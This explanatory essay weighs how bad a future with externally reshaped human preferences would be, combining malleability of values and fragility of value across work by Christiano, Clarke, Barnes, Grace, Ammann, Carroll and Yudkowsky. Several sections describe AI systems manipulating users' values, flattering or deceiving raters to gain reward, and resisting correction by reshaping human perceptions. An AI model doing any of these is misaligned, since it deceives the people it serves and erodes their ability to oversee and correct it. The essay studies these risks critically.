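# How bad would a future be in which human preferences are shaped from outside? Malleable people and fragile value

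## What an influenced future is, and the two factors that decide how bad it is

An influenced future is a long-run future steered by human preferences that some outside party or process has substantially shaped. That influence could come from AI systems, a state, a market, or a religious or political movement. People survive in such a future and often get what they want. The worry is where those wants came from and what the world loses when people act on them.

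In a hypothetical prosperous country two generations from now, people live long and work little. Nine in ten sincerely tell pollsters that they approve of how things are run. Most of them grew up with an AI tutor, ask an AI assistant about anything important and spend their evenings with an AI companion. The firms behind these systems earn more when users want what the systems can supply cheaply, and over some decades users came to want it. Nobody forced people to change, but they now care little about governing themselves, raising children or exploring beyond the Earth, all of which mattered to their grandparents.

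How bad this is depends largely on how malleable people are and how fragile value is. Malleability is how much, and for how long, a given amount of outside pressure changes what people value. Fragility of value is the thesis, best known from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that strongly pursuing slightly wrong values loses most of what the right values would have achieved. If the grandchildren's wishes have moved only a little, or if slightly different wishes still lead to a world nearly as good, there may be little to regret.

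The word "substantially" in the definition is vague, and probably has to be. Parents, schools, churches and advertisers have always shaped people's preferences, so a definition that counted every such influence would cover all of history. The cases of interest differ in degree, because one source influences a great many people for decades and gains from the result largely regardless of whether those people end up better off.

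### How to score such a future

Calling values "slightly wrong" presupposes a standard, meaning the values used to judge a future good or bad. Four obvious candidates are the values people held before the influence, the values they hold after it, the values they would hold on reflection (after informed and undistorted thought), and impartial values that belong to nobody. The grandchildren in the invented country rate their world highly by their own values, but their grandparents would not, and we don't know how either generation would rate it on reflection.

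Value change can also be legitimate or illegitimate, depending on how it happens. Legitimate change respects the person's own part in making it, as when someone reads, argues, tries a new way of life and decides to keep it, whereas manipulation bypasses that part. *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, an essay on AI systems whose predictions alter the people they predict, gives two signs of illegitimate change: the people had no meaningful active role in it, and the process reduced their ability to correct course. Its everyday example is a recommender system, which picks the order in which people see things and so pulls an audience towards tastes that are easier to predict. A related 2023 workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor block legitimate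 ones, so freezing everyone's values in place would also be a failure.

Futures can be compared on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future, one as good as people could reach if things went exceptionally well, is 1. A future full of suffering can fall below 0. Where other futures fall depends on how value grows with resources, meaning the matter and energy that a civilisation could ever reach. On a linear view, the most value achievable grows in proportion to the resources used well, so a civilisation that uses 1% of them perfectly and gets nothing from the rest scores 0.01. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling as resources grow, so the same civilisation might score close to 1.

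Lock-in is a state of the world, or a set of values, that no one can correct any longer. If people later put a bad century right, the loss is limited to that century, so over the very long run nearly all the loss comes from mistakes that are never corrected.

### What changes in a mind, and how long it stays changed

"Changing someone's mind" covers several different things, and evidence about one of them is often poor evidence about the rest.

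Beliefs are about how things are. Suppose a police department hides its failures and citizens feel safe as a result. Their values haven't changed, and they would be angry if they saw the true figures. People whose values had changed wouldn't mind the same figures. This gives a rough test for whether a public has been deceived or has had its values reshaped, which matters in practice because honest information corrects only the deception.

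Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, distinguishes beliefs that strongly influence what people do from beliefs they profess mainly to show which group they belong to. Professed beliefs are probably easier to change and less consequential. Barnes does not dismiss them, though, because the more people profess a belief for show, the more likely it is that some of them will take it seriously and act on it.

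Tastes relate to deep values in a somewhat similar way. People want opera and delicate manners in one era and rock music in another. Some live in big houses with their kin, and others prefer a quiet flat. Katja Grace (2024), in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, uses such examples to suggest that people's surface wants change a great deal while their deep values may (arguably, she says) stay the same. Her main point is that an AI system with odd wishes of its own would not have to conquer the world to see some of them fulfilled. It could write essays and make videos, or, if it talks with billions of people a day, it could just take its values for granted in conversation. In her deliberately silly example, the system likes red vertical stripes near the letter X, so it promotes a logo, an emoji and a slang word that put them there.

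The size of a change is also separate from its duration, and Barnes's benchmark for highly competent persuasion shows why both matter. A person talks with an AI avatar, knowing that it may lie and fake evidence. The system meets the benchmark if there is an even chance that the person then trusts the avatar above other sources, now and for the next few days. Barnes points out that the effect need not be permanent, as long as the person returns for more before it wears off. An experiment in which opinions drift back after a month is therefore much less reassuring about an assistant that people consult every morning than about a single leaflet.

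I think much of the disagreement about AI is fairly clearly about the amount of pressure, which the definition of malleability holds fixed.

Barnes finds no clear examples of easy, scalable ways to influence people, and she expects none because ancestors whom any stranger could persuade in one conversation would have fared badly. About 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. But existing persuasion involves little personal time with each target. Friends and partners probably sway people far more than advertisements do, although good data are scarce, and an AI companion could supply that kind of contact for months. People's views could therefore change a lot even if people became no easier to persuade than they are today.

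### Where the question came from

The question of how bad such a future would be grew out of *What failure looks like* (2019), in which Paul Christiano set out to replace the picture of a malicious AI that seizes power overnight. The slower half of his account starts from the fact that some goals are easier to pursue by trial and error than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, but helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice offers no such quick signal and requires understanding what would make the advice good. The same difference exists between raising reported life satisfaction and helping a person live well, and between cutting reported crime and preventing crime.

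Machine learning widens the gap, because it can search a huge range of strategies for anything that gives fast, measurable feedback. Society therefore has these systems pursue proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people care about. The proxies work well at first. Later, companies profit mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces make people feel safe by suppressing complaints. People notice and fix some of these problems, but finding fixes eventually becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so they leave that to trial and error too, again aimed at a measurable target.

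People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they do get richer for a while and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano's story ends with humanity spreading through the stars while present-day human values are one force among many, and not an especially strong one. His examples mix deception with reshaped preferences, so not every part of the story is an influenced future in the strict sense. The consumer whom a company has taught to want its product is in an influenced future, but the citizen with false crime figures may simply be misinformed.

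Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, noticed two gaps in this account. Christiano had not fully explained why people would be unable to repair the situation, nor how bad the resulting world would be. Clarke spent most of his effort on the repair problem and described five mechanisms that could produce lock-in:

- Short-term incentives: a firm or government that holds back from using AI loses ground to those that do not, so restraint requires collective action.
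- Regulatory capture: people who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them.
- Genuine ambiguity: the measurable indicators all look good, and critics have only a vague sense that the world could be better.
- Dependency and deskilling: society cannot run without the systems, and nobody trains the doctors or lawyers who could replace them.
- Opposition: the systems resist correction, whether by manipulating human values and perceptions or by more direct means.

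Clarke uses the first three to explain delay and the last two to explain how delay becomes permanent. Dependency seems the weaker of those two explanations, since people depend on electricity and still improve the grid. They can repair a system they depend on as long as they can tell that something is wrong with it. Manipulating people's values undermines that ability, so malleability affects whether a future gets locked in as well as how good life in it is. Clarke also cites historical precedents, including the colonisation of New Zealand, but calls them far from decisive.

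Clarke describes four outcomes, from worst to best. In the worst, humans become so much weaker than AI systems that they slowly die out, much as insect species do today. In the second, medicine has cured disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities. Clarke rates both as worse than the present. He rates the third as better than today, because human values keep some influence and humanity uses 1% of the resources within its reach. In the fourth, which he rates as much better than today, people lead fairly worthwhile lives with help from AI systems. They corrected these systems' proxies along the way until the proxies captured much of what people value, although humanity still does not use all the resources it could.

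Clarke thought Christiano had the 1% world in mind, but could not see why it should be the most likely outcome and called the matter an "important open question". The question is hard partly because Clarke's range compares each outcome with the present. Compared with the best feasible future, the 1% world could lose 99% of the value on the linear view and almost none on a bounded one. Clarke also calls lives in the virtual-reality world unrewarding, but people whose preferences had been thoroughly reshaped might say their lives are rewarding, and how bad that world is would then depend on the standard used to judge it.

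Clarke suggested making progress by looking at human institutions that already chase proxies. CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and reward officers, at first made cities much safer, but it also gave officers reasons to misreport. In one year New York's recorded crime was down 80%, while officers in interviews put the true fall at around 40%. Clarke finds it plausible that the pressure on these numbers left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been. Academic careers that depend on publication counts seem to him a milder case, because the pressure does some harm but much important work still gets done. Two examples cannot settle how fragile value is, and both involve people with common sense and colleagues who can catch them cheating. But they show that the harm from pursuing a flawed measure can range from slight to greater than the whole benefit.

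Some readers doubted that the milder outcomes could last. Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's essay, argued that there is no sharp line between a law-enforcement system running education programmes and one rewiring human brains to turn people into perfectly law-abiding puppets. He thought that pursuing almost any measurable goal hard enough would leave nothing recognisably human, though this might take decades. This is the strongest form of the fragility thesis, and it assumes that somebody does pursue a goal that hard.

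Richard Ngo doubted the story from the opposite side. In the discussion under his essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* (2021), he asked for reasons to think that the harms would outweigh what AI adds to human reasoning. He pointed out that machines surpassed human muscle long ago, and said he would have made the same complaint about a warning on those grounds a few centuries ago. Christiano replied that muscle power serves any long-term goal equally well, whereas automated reasoning may serve some goals much better than others, so people could benefit enormously and still lose relative influence over where the world goes. He also allowed that everything might "look dandy from the human perspective" because humans could no longer perceive or act in the real world effectively. The exchange did not settle how bad the loss of influence would be. Ngo's question still stands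 if value is robust, because a drop in relative influence then need not make the future much worse.

### Four combinations

Christiano, Clarke and Barnes all touch on malleability and fragility, but none of them names the two as a pair. Barnes organizes her essay around two different broad factors, whether the technology is feasible and how society responds. Work on persuasion and work on fragile value have mostly developed separately, so the pairing is best treated only as a useful way to organize the two literatures.

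Suppose first that minds are hard to change and value is robust, meaning that pursuing somewhat wrong goals still achieves most of what pursuing the right ones would. For example, a family that has bought the same toothpaste for thirty years keeps buying it despite a rival brand's nightly advertisements. If the advertisements had persuaded them to switch, their teeth would have been about as clean.

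In the next case, minds are still stubborn but value is fragile. A waiter urges a woman with a severe nut allergy to try a sauce with only a little nut oil in it. Even a small departure from what she wants would be a disaster, but she refuses and enjoys her meal.

Clothing shows what happens when minds are easy to change and value is robust. Every few years the fashion trade persuades millions of people that trousers should be wider or narrower, and they stay warm and rather enjoy the change. Grace's red stripes are another example. She notes that if people like communicating and their symbols also happen to satisfy some system's obscure preference, everyone seems to gain. A reader's comment on her essay shows the limit of this example, since a system that wanted all humans to spend all their time making stripes would be much harder to live with.

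In the remaining case, people's preferences are easy to change and value is fragile. For example, a man saving for old age has a friendly adviser who works on commission. Over several years, the adviser brings him to care slightly less about safety and slightly more about the thrill of a large return. The man's priorities change only a little and he approves of every decision, but by seventy he has no savings left.

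The two factors combine more like a multiplication than a sum. Outside pressure and malleability together determine how far people's goals move, and fragility determines how much worse the world gets with each step. High fragility therefore does no harm if the goals stay where they were, and the goals can move a long way with the world remaining nearly as good if fragility is low.

This reasoning concerns the harm that influence adds. If value is fragile and people's values were already somewhat wrong, a population that nobody can sway will build a poor future anyway, and some malleability would help because better arguments could still persuade people. Malleable people can also change back. Their malleability becomes a lasting danger mainly when one source keeps influencing them, or when it changes them once and then removes their means of changing again.

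The two factors may also offset each other, because the preferences that change most easily, such as those in fashion and slang, seem to be the ones whose change does the least harm. The deep values whose loss might be ruinous may hardly change under ordinary pressure. If so, most observable influence is harmless, and the speed at which tastes change is a poor measure of the danger. Barnes's case of misplaced trust is a possible exception. An assistant may become someone's preferred source of advice just by being reliable about everyday matters. That preference looks shallow, but a person who relies on the assistant in this way also lets it filter what they read and hear, so their later views on deeper questions will depend on it.

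## Philosophical analysis: by whose values is a changed future judged?

If people come to love the future they get, it isn't obvious that anyone has grounds to call it bad, because those who would have complained will have died or changed their minds. The same future can be terrible, excellent or anything in between, depending on whose values we use to judge it.

Suppose the people of a fishing town want to run their own harbour, keep up a noisy town meeting and see their children take over the boats. A company then gives every household an AI assistant. Thirty years later, the townspeople want comfort, quiet and the company's serial dramas. Machines now run the harbour, nobody has called a meeting for a decade, and the dramas are excellent. This outcome scores 10 out of 100 by the old wishes and 90 by the new ones.

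*Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference as satisfied when its content comes true, even if the person doesn't know about it or feel fulfilled, so these figures don't measure anyone's mood. Under this definition, the old wish for a town meeting stays unsatisfied even after the last person who longed for the meetings has died. The two figures are shares of different lists of wishes, so they have no common unit, and averaging them to 50 would mean nothing.

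### One town, four scores

The town scores 10 when judged by the values people held before the influence. The main attraction of this standard is that it gives the company no credit for changing what people want. But it also means that no change in values can count as moral progress. If the town's founders had wanted to keep women out of the meeting, their descendants' decision to admit women would count as a loss.

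AI could turn that objection into a practical problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants built to follow users' historical preferences could, if enough people used them, tie everyone to ageing values and slow a society's moral development. People's earlier values may also not be fully formed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral choices shift over time, and notes that some participants may still have been working out their preferences. For those participants, later choices would be the better guide.

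The town scores 90 by the values people hold afterwards. These are the people who have to live there, and it is hard to see why their dead relatives' values should override theirs. The problem with this standard is that brainwashing can also produce a high score. If a company got the same result by drugging the water supply, the town would still score 90, and if the company changed people's values more thoroughly, it might score 100. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a process in which a system's own objectives gradually become what its users want, so that it appears to be serving them. Laundered preferences count as much as any others by this standard.

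Judging by people's values on reflection seems to avoid both problems, because people who reflected could endorse admitting women to the meeting and still condemn drugging the water. To score the town this way, someone would have to work out what its people would conclude if they understood how the company made its money and had tried both ways of life. Perhaps they would be glad to be rid of the meetings but miss the boats badly, and the town would score 40. But reflection takes information, time and people to argue with, and in this town the assistant supplies most of the information and much of the argument. If the assistant can steer people's reflection, the town may score 90 again.

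Telling help from steering is hard. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together, lists as an open question how to evaluate whether an AI agent is giving genuine moral assistance or subtle manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with AI disempower users, needed a working rule. It treats a change of mind as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents their own values. It also excuses changes that follow naturally from correcting a factual mistake. These are sensible rules for reading transcripts, but a really successful manipulation would leave the user feeling the same way. (Different people might also end up with different values on reflection, which bears on how fragile value is.)

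Impartial values do not depend on what the townspeople want, so the company cannot raise its score by changing their preferences. The score depends on which impartial values are correct. It might be 85 if only pleasure matters, or 15 if self-government and skilled work matter in themselves. Using this standard requires a moral truth that people can discover, or a stand-in that they are willing to use. Work on poverty and the position of women has produced one of the best-developed stand-ins.

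### Contentment that adapts

Philosophers worried about people being content with deprivation long before AI became a concern. In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster described adaptive preferences using the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, someone who cannot fulfil a wish unknowingly comes to reject it, because wanting something out of reach is painful. Elster was criticizing the idea that satisfying people's wants is the test of a just society. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, but by that test keeping them from him does no harm, since he no longer wants them.

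This fox is mistaken about grapes, and tasting one would correct him. Another fox might lose his appetite for grapes while knowing that they are sweet, and he has no mistake for the truth to correct. The townspeople resemble the second fox. His case also suggests that preferences can be influenced without persuasion, because whoever decides which grapes are within reach will have some control over which grapes foxes want.

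Adapting to circumstances is not always objectionable. A woman who cannot afford to travel might deliberately learn to love her own city. Philosophers call this character planning, and some argue that it can add to her autonomy because she knows what she is doing and why. On their account, the problem with the fox is that his preferences change without his awareness. By the same reasoning, we might ask whether people in the fishing town would keep their new wishes after learning exactly how the company had produced them.

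The economist-philosopher Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum instead developed the capability approach, which focuses on what people are effectively able to do and to be (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Capability Approach*). In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy and offers a list of central human capabilities to use in their place. She acknowledges that the list includes things many women have not wanted for themselves. She limits the paternalism by making capability the political goal, so a woman must be able to take part in politics, for example, but may decide not to.

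By this stand-in, if anyone may still call a meeting and the boats are still for sale, the townspeople have kept the relevant capabilities and just don't use them. Oddly, a capability theorist might therefore find little wrong with the town, unless years of relying on the assistant had weakened people's ability to think about how to live.

Judging other people's preferences can also be condescending. In *Adaptive preferences*, Khader asks whether such preferences are failures of autonomy or of well-being, and argues that calling them failures of autonomy is especially likely to make others discount what deprived people say about their own lives. Critics similarly worry that outsiders who pity disabled people will discount their reports of being content. People in an influenced future deserve some of the same caution, because they may have learned something about quiet evenings that their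 grandparents had no chance to learn.

### Judging the change instead of the result

Nora Ammann (2023) avoids ranking the old values against the new. *Premise one* first argues that values really do change. People have limited minds and keep meeting situations they have never considered, so they cannot already hold a value that covers each one. One could object that deep values stay fixed and only the means change. For example, someone who likes chocolate loses interest in a yellow box on learning that it is empty, but still likes chocolate. Ammann answers that this objection explains too much, because one can always invent a deeper fixed value to explain away any change. This is a fair point about method, but it does not show that deep values change as easily as shallow ones.

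This is the basis for the two duties she gives AI systems in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. Her examples of legitimate and illegitimate change all involve jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques on its members. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system supplies one jazz video after another. All three end up loving jazz, so its merits cannot explain why Elsa's case is troubling. Ammann judges each change by how far the person determined the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel passes this test, Elsa fails it, and Finley is somewhere in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not set out to find anything, and the platform had its own commercial reasons for what it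 showed.

The duty not to block legitimate change rests on people's freedom to shape their own lives. Most people would call a society authoritarian if it arbitrarily stopped its members from exploring new values. An AI assistant could have a similar but milder effect if it recommended only hobbies that fit what its user already likes.

Self-determination has several weak points as a test:

- Children determine very little about how they acquire their first values, and Ammann herself names parenting and education as cases that her account still has to face.
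- Some worthwhile changes are impossible to stop halfway. Becoming a parent alters what many people care about, and nobody can redirect it after a month.
- The test forbids some good outcomes. Ammann accepts that it would rule out pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. She thinks that abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse.
- Influence can remove the wish to turn back. Every household in the fishing town could switch off its assistant tomorrow, and none wants to.

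Even a perfect test of legitimacy would not measure how bad the resulting future would be. It could establish that the company had wronged the townspeople, but a small wrong in the process might lead to an enormous loss or to none.

### Capture by consent

Some of the most effective value change is voluntary, or close to it. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple who refused to go to the opera on holiday because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits. He calls this value capture, which occurs when a person has rich or still-forming values, an institution or device presents a simplified version of them, and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate the person's reasoning in that area.

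His main case is American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants read about each school's mission, visited, talked to people and often thought hard about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Some schools concentrated on research, others on corporate work or on helping poor communities nearby. The ranking depended mostly on incoming students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment. A school that kept to an unusual mission dropped in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their distinctive missions.

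Nguyen treats the schools and the students differently. Administrators may have kept their old values and given in to pressure. But most students seemed to care about the ranking itself, and assumed the aim was to get into the "best" school on the list. Nobody had brainwashed them, and they could have ignored the list at any time, so they seem to pass much of Ammann's test, although few did the exploring that makes Daniel's case so clear.

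Values from outside do harm when people adopt them exactly as an institution supplies them. It is not a problem that people get most of their first values from family, religion or friends, since they then adapt those values. Likewise, an aspiring immigration lawyer has not been captured by school rankings if she wants a well-ranked school for the influence it brings and weighs that against good training in activism. Institutions need measures that are stable and easy to compare across many offices, so their measures leave out whatever is subtle or particular to one person's life. People who adopt these measures get clear goals and an easy way to justify themselves, and Nguyen accepts that these benefits may sometimes be worth the loss.

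Value capture is a problem for any standard that compares a person's values before and after a change. Some students had not yet worked out what they wanted when they found the ranking, so there are no settled earlier values to compare against. In other cases the change doesn't show in what people say they value. An academic may still say she aims at truth and wisdom while she judges every paper by its citations, which Nguyen calls application capture. A survey of her values would find no change over twenty years, which suggests that surveys can seriously understate malleability.

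### Modelling a person whose wishes can change

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the system acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what happens. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function. The same person can therefore score the same step differently under different values of θ, and the model doesn't specify which score counts. The paper calls a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every θ the person could reach.

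In their example, Bob in his natural state never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he should come to believe them. Once influenced, he always wants to see them. Natural Bob scores the first exposure −100, and influenced Bob scores each later one +100. If a system adds up the scores as Bob gives them, the total is −100 after one step, +100 after three and +800 after ten. By that total, converting him is the best policy for any run longer than two steps.

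Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple case with two reward functions and a switch that cannot be undone. If the average reward after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, influence becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead. This is because the gain recurs at every step, so over a very long future it would outweigh almost any one-off loss from changing someone. Planning only one step ahead does not reliably prevent influence, because clickbait brings reward immediately and the user's disillusionment comes later.

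The paper compares eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converting Bob pays even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can entrench early preferences, or make the person miserable later |
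| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on improving on that path, and bad influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on how θ develops | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
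| Privileged reward | One θ that someone has judged correct | Someone has to choose it, and influence away from it can still pay |
| ParetoUD | Every θ the person could reach | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

Initial reward corresponds to judging by the values held before the change, and final reward to judging by those held afterwards. Privileged reward can represent either reflection or impartial value, depending on how someone picks the correct θ. Initial reward is not always safe, even though it gives no credit for later preferences. If Bob is already a believer at the start, the system will keep him one and reconvert him if he ever recovers. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, eventually makes him hate it, and keeps him there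 even though he now values each step at −10.

Some of these objectives resemble those used to train existing systems. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time come close to optimizing real-time reward. Chatbots are usually trained on human ratings, which is close to optimizing final reward because raters judge a response after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain flattery and deception by chatbots, since winning over the rater is one way to get a good rating.

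ParetoUD is their own attempt at a cautious rule. Let V(θ, π) be the total reward that θ would expect from policy π. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if V(θ, π) ≥ V(θ, inaction) for every reachable θ. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one to which no other passing policy is better for some θ and worse for none. This ensures that no version of the person is worse off than if the system had done nothing. But Bob's two versions disagree about everything the system can do, so only inaction passes.

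Changing the story without changing the mathematics can reverse people's verdict on Bob. If the unwanted videos were instead a treatment that a depressed man first resists and later welcomes, many people would side with his later self. The two cases have the same formal structure, so no formula based only on preferences and how they change can always give the right verdict. This is probably the paper's most important result for futures in which preferences are shaped from outside.

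Bob and Derek are toy examples, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. The model also assumes that someone knows every possible θ and how each arises. Carroll and colleagues reply that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. Their baseline of inaction is harder to apply to a whole society, because schools, markets and churches were already shaping everyone, and it is unclear what people would have valued without influence. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without an agreed theory of changing selves.

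Later replies try to supply what the formal structure lacks. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. They treat alignment as governing how these layers develop over time, so that the development stays coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. The paper's July 2026 version argues that ParetoUD shows how robustness alone makes alignment trivial unless one adds a way to evaluate changes in preference.

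Distinguishing layers of preference could help in an easy version of Bob's case, where his craving for conspiracy videos conflicts with a lasting commitment to the truth. It helps much less once the influence has reached his deepest values. Asking what he would endorse on reflection is also only as reliable as his reflection. *Moral Change or Noise?* proposes different techniques for different changes, such as reweighting the data when a change is legitimate and using noise-tolerant training when choices merely fluctuate. Choosing between them requires knowing why a particular person changed, and the paper says that suitable methods are still missing. These replies therefore depend on a judgement about which changes are acceptable, and Carroll and colleagues had argued earlier that such judgements are hard to avoid.

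### What the standard does to malleability and fragility

How far the company can change the townspeople's wishes is a fact about the townspeople, whoever is judging. Fragility concerns how bad such a change would be, and that depends on the standard used to judge it.

If we judge a changed future by the values people held before the change, every step away from their old wishes risks a loss, so highly malleable people could lose nearly everything. If we judge it by impartial values, the direction of change also matters, and a company that reshapes a town's wishes might accidentally improve the town if the old wishes were bad. If we judge it by the values people would reach on reflection, malleability can move their goals away from those values and may also spoil the thinking that would have revealed the mistake.

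Even complete malleability does little harm when judged by the values people hold afterwards. By that standard, the townspeople are pursuing the right goals by definition, so there is no error in their goals for fragility to make worse. The town loses only the 10 points by which it falls short of its new wishes, and the company could remove even that loss by changing people a little more.

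## Arguments and models on how fragile value is

Unless the townspeople's new wishes are right by definition, it matters how much worse the town gets with each step those wishes move. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave one of the bleakest answers in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. He claimed that a future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that steer it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people revise their morals, such as a wish to be fair or to have good reasons.)

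The thesis is compatible with a very strange future. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings who look nothing like us and live lives that no one today could understand, as long as their values developed from human ones.

He first argues that valuable things come about only if somebody wants them and acts to produce them, so a wonderful future will not happen once nobody is working towards it. He then claims that human value has several dimensions, and that losing just one can sometimes ruin the rest. A mind with nearly every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feelings of discovery and love, but did not care whether they came from anything real, would end up as its own experience machine. He also imagines a mind that values everything except conscious experience and makes real discoveries that nobody is there to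 enjoy, though he isn't sure this is possible. He grants that many single losses would not be ruinous.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not acquire boredom. Exploring is useful for almost any goal, but only up to a point. He expects an efficient maximizer to explore for a while and then stick with the best option it had found, because wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution gave to humans.

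The last step is that nobody tries to restore a missing value if it is the one that would have made them object to its loss, because there is "nothing left to want to bring it back". For example, a mind without boredom does not find it tedious to have the same experience over and over.

This step is weaker when the minds are human. A population that has lost interest in governing itself still has some eccentrics, records of old speeches, and children who dislike being told what to do. Any of these could revive the interest, unless the influence continues with each new generation.

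The fragility thesis and the claim that human values are hard to write down are often confused, but either could be true without the other. A four-digit PIN is easy to write down but useless if one digit is wrong, while a landscape painting would take many pages to describe but could still be good with a small detail missing. In a future where people's preferences are shaped from outside, nobody has to write human values down, because people still hold them, perhaps somewhat altered. The worry about such a future is therefore almost entirely about fragility.

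### Grace's challenge

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace doubted the argument that value is fragile. She noticed that the usual examples leave out a whole value, such as consciousness, which seemed to her like forgetting to mention nostrils when describing a face. A machine that has learned from many faces makes different errors, and its model of a face, though imperfect, is usually still very face-like. She guessed that values learned this way would also be much closer to human values than a list written by hand.

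Grace also objected that the argument assumes an AI system takes over the world suddenly and keeps its first values forever. If AI becomes a growing part of a world that people can still alter, the outcome depends on how fast its influence grows compared with how fast people correct it. Individuals, companies and political contests already pull the world away from what most people value, while law and social pressure pull it back. She thought it an open empirical question whether imperfect AI would worsen that balance.

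Critics replied that she was mostly arguing against a different claim. Yudkowsky's essay is about how much the worth of the future changes when the values guiding it change. It does not predict that anyone will type values into a machine, or that the machine will seize power overnight. Whether AI will control the future, and whether people could regain control, are separate questions.

Other readers objected that "slightly wrong" means little without a measure of distance. Two goals that look alike to a person may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a vision network, they often get noisy patterns that don't resemble any recognizable object.

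Grace's observation about the examples still holds after these replies. Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on fragility, agrees that her examples are quite specific kinds of "slightly different", although he points out that Yudkowsky sometimes extends the claim to small alterations in general. Her point about correction also holds, as a point about how long a mistake lasts. The critics are right that nobody can answer "is value fragile?" without specifying how the values are wrong and how hard anyone pursues them. Their worry about distance is weaker for influenced people, since a woman raised by an AI tutor may have an idea of friendship that is thin but still recognisable.

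The thesis is provably false if a "slightly wrong" standard is one that comes close to the true value of every possible outcome. Let U(x) be the true value of an outcome x and V(x) its value according to the slightly wrong standard, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If someone picks the outcome x that is best by V, and y is the best by U, then U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε. With errors of at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen outcome is at most 0.04 worse than the best one, however hard anyone optimizes.

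Fragility therefore requires two sets of values that disagree badly about some states of the world, even if they agree about all the familiar ones. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* uses a weaker and more realistic definition of a good proxy, under which disagreements larger than a set tolerance are merely improbable among sampled states of the world. Disaster is still possible in rare states, and a powerful optimizer may well steer toward them.

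### Slightly different people

If value is fragile in Carlsmith's sense, then for any two agents whose values on reflection differ slightly, a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will usually be worth little by the other's.

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith gives the best argument he knows for this. A and B rank ordinary options in much the same way, but extreme optimization searches a vastly larger set of options, where the correlation between their rankings may break down. If it breaks down completely, B learns nothing about an outcome's worth from the fact that it is the best possible for A, so B should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith calls this argument imprecise, because someone would still have to explain when and why the correlation fails.

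A does not have to be a machine. Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily accept a universe that repeats its best moments forever, or one full of people in experience machines, but Yudkowsky's essay treats both as nearly worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. With unlimited power, though, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the writer Scott Alexander, in which train lines share a track across San Francisco, so passengers travelling within the city can take any of them, and then run to opposite ends of the bay.

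Taken far enough, this reasoning implies that one can't trust anyone else with the future, or even one's own future self, since a good book or some indigestion might change one's values slightly. Carlsmith rejects that conclusion because he expects that many people would do far better than a machine that turned everything into paperclips. But he also thinks that anyone who relies on human values converging after reflection should argue for that hypothesis, which he calls "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended".

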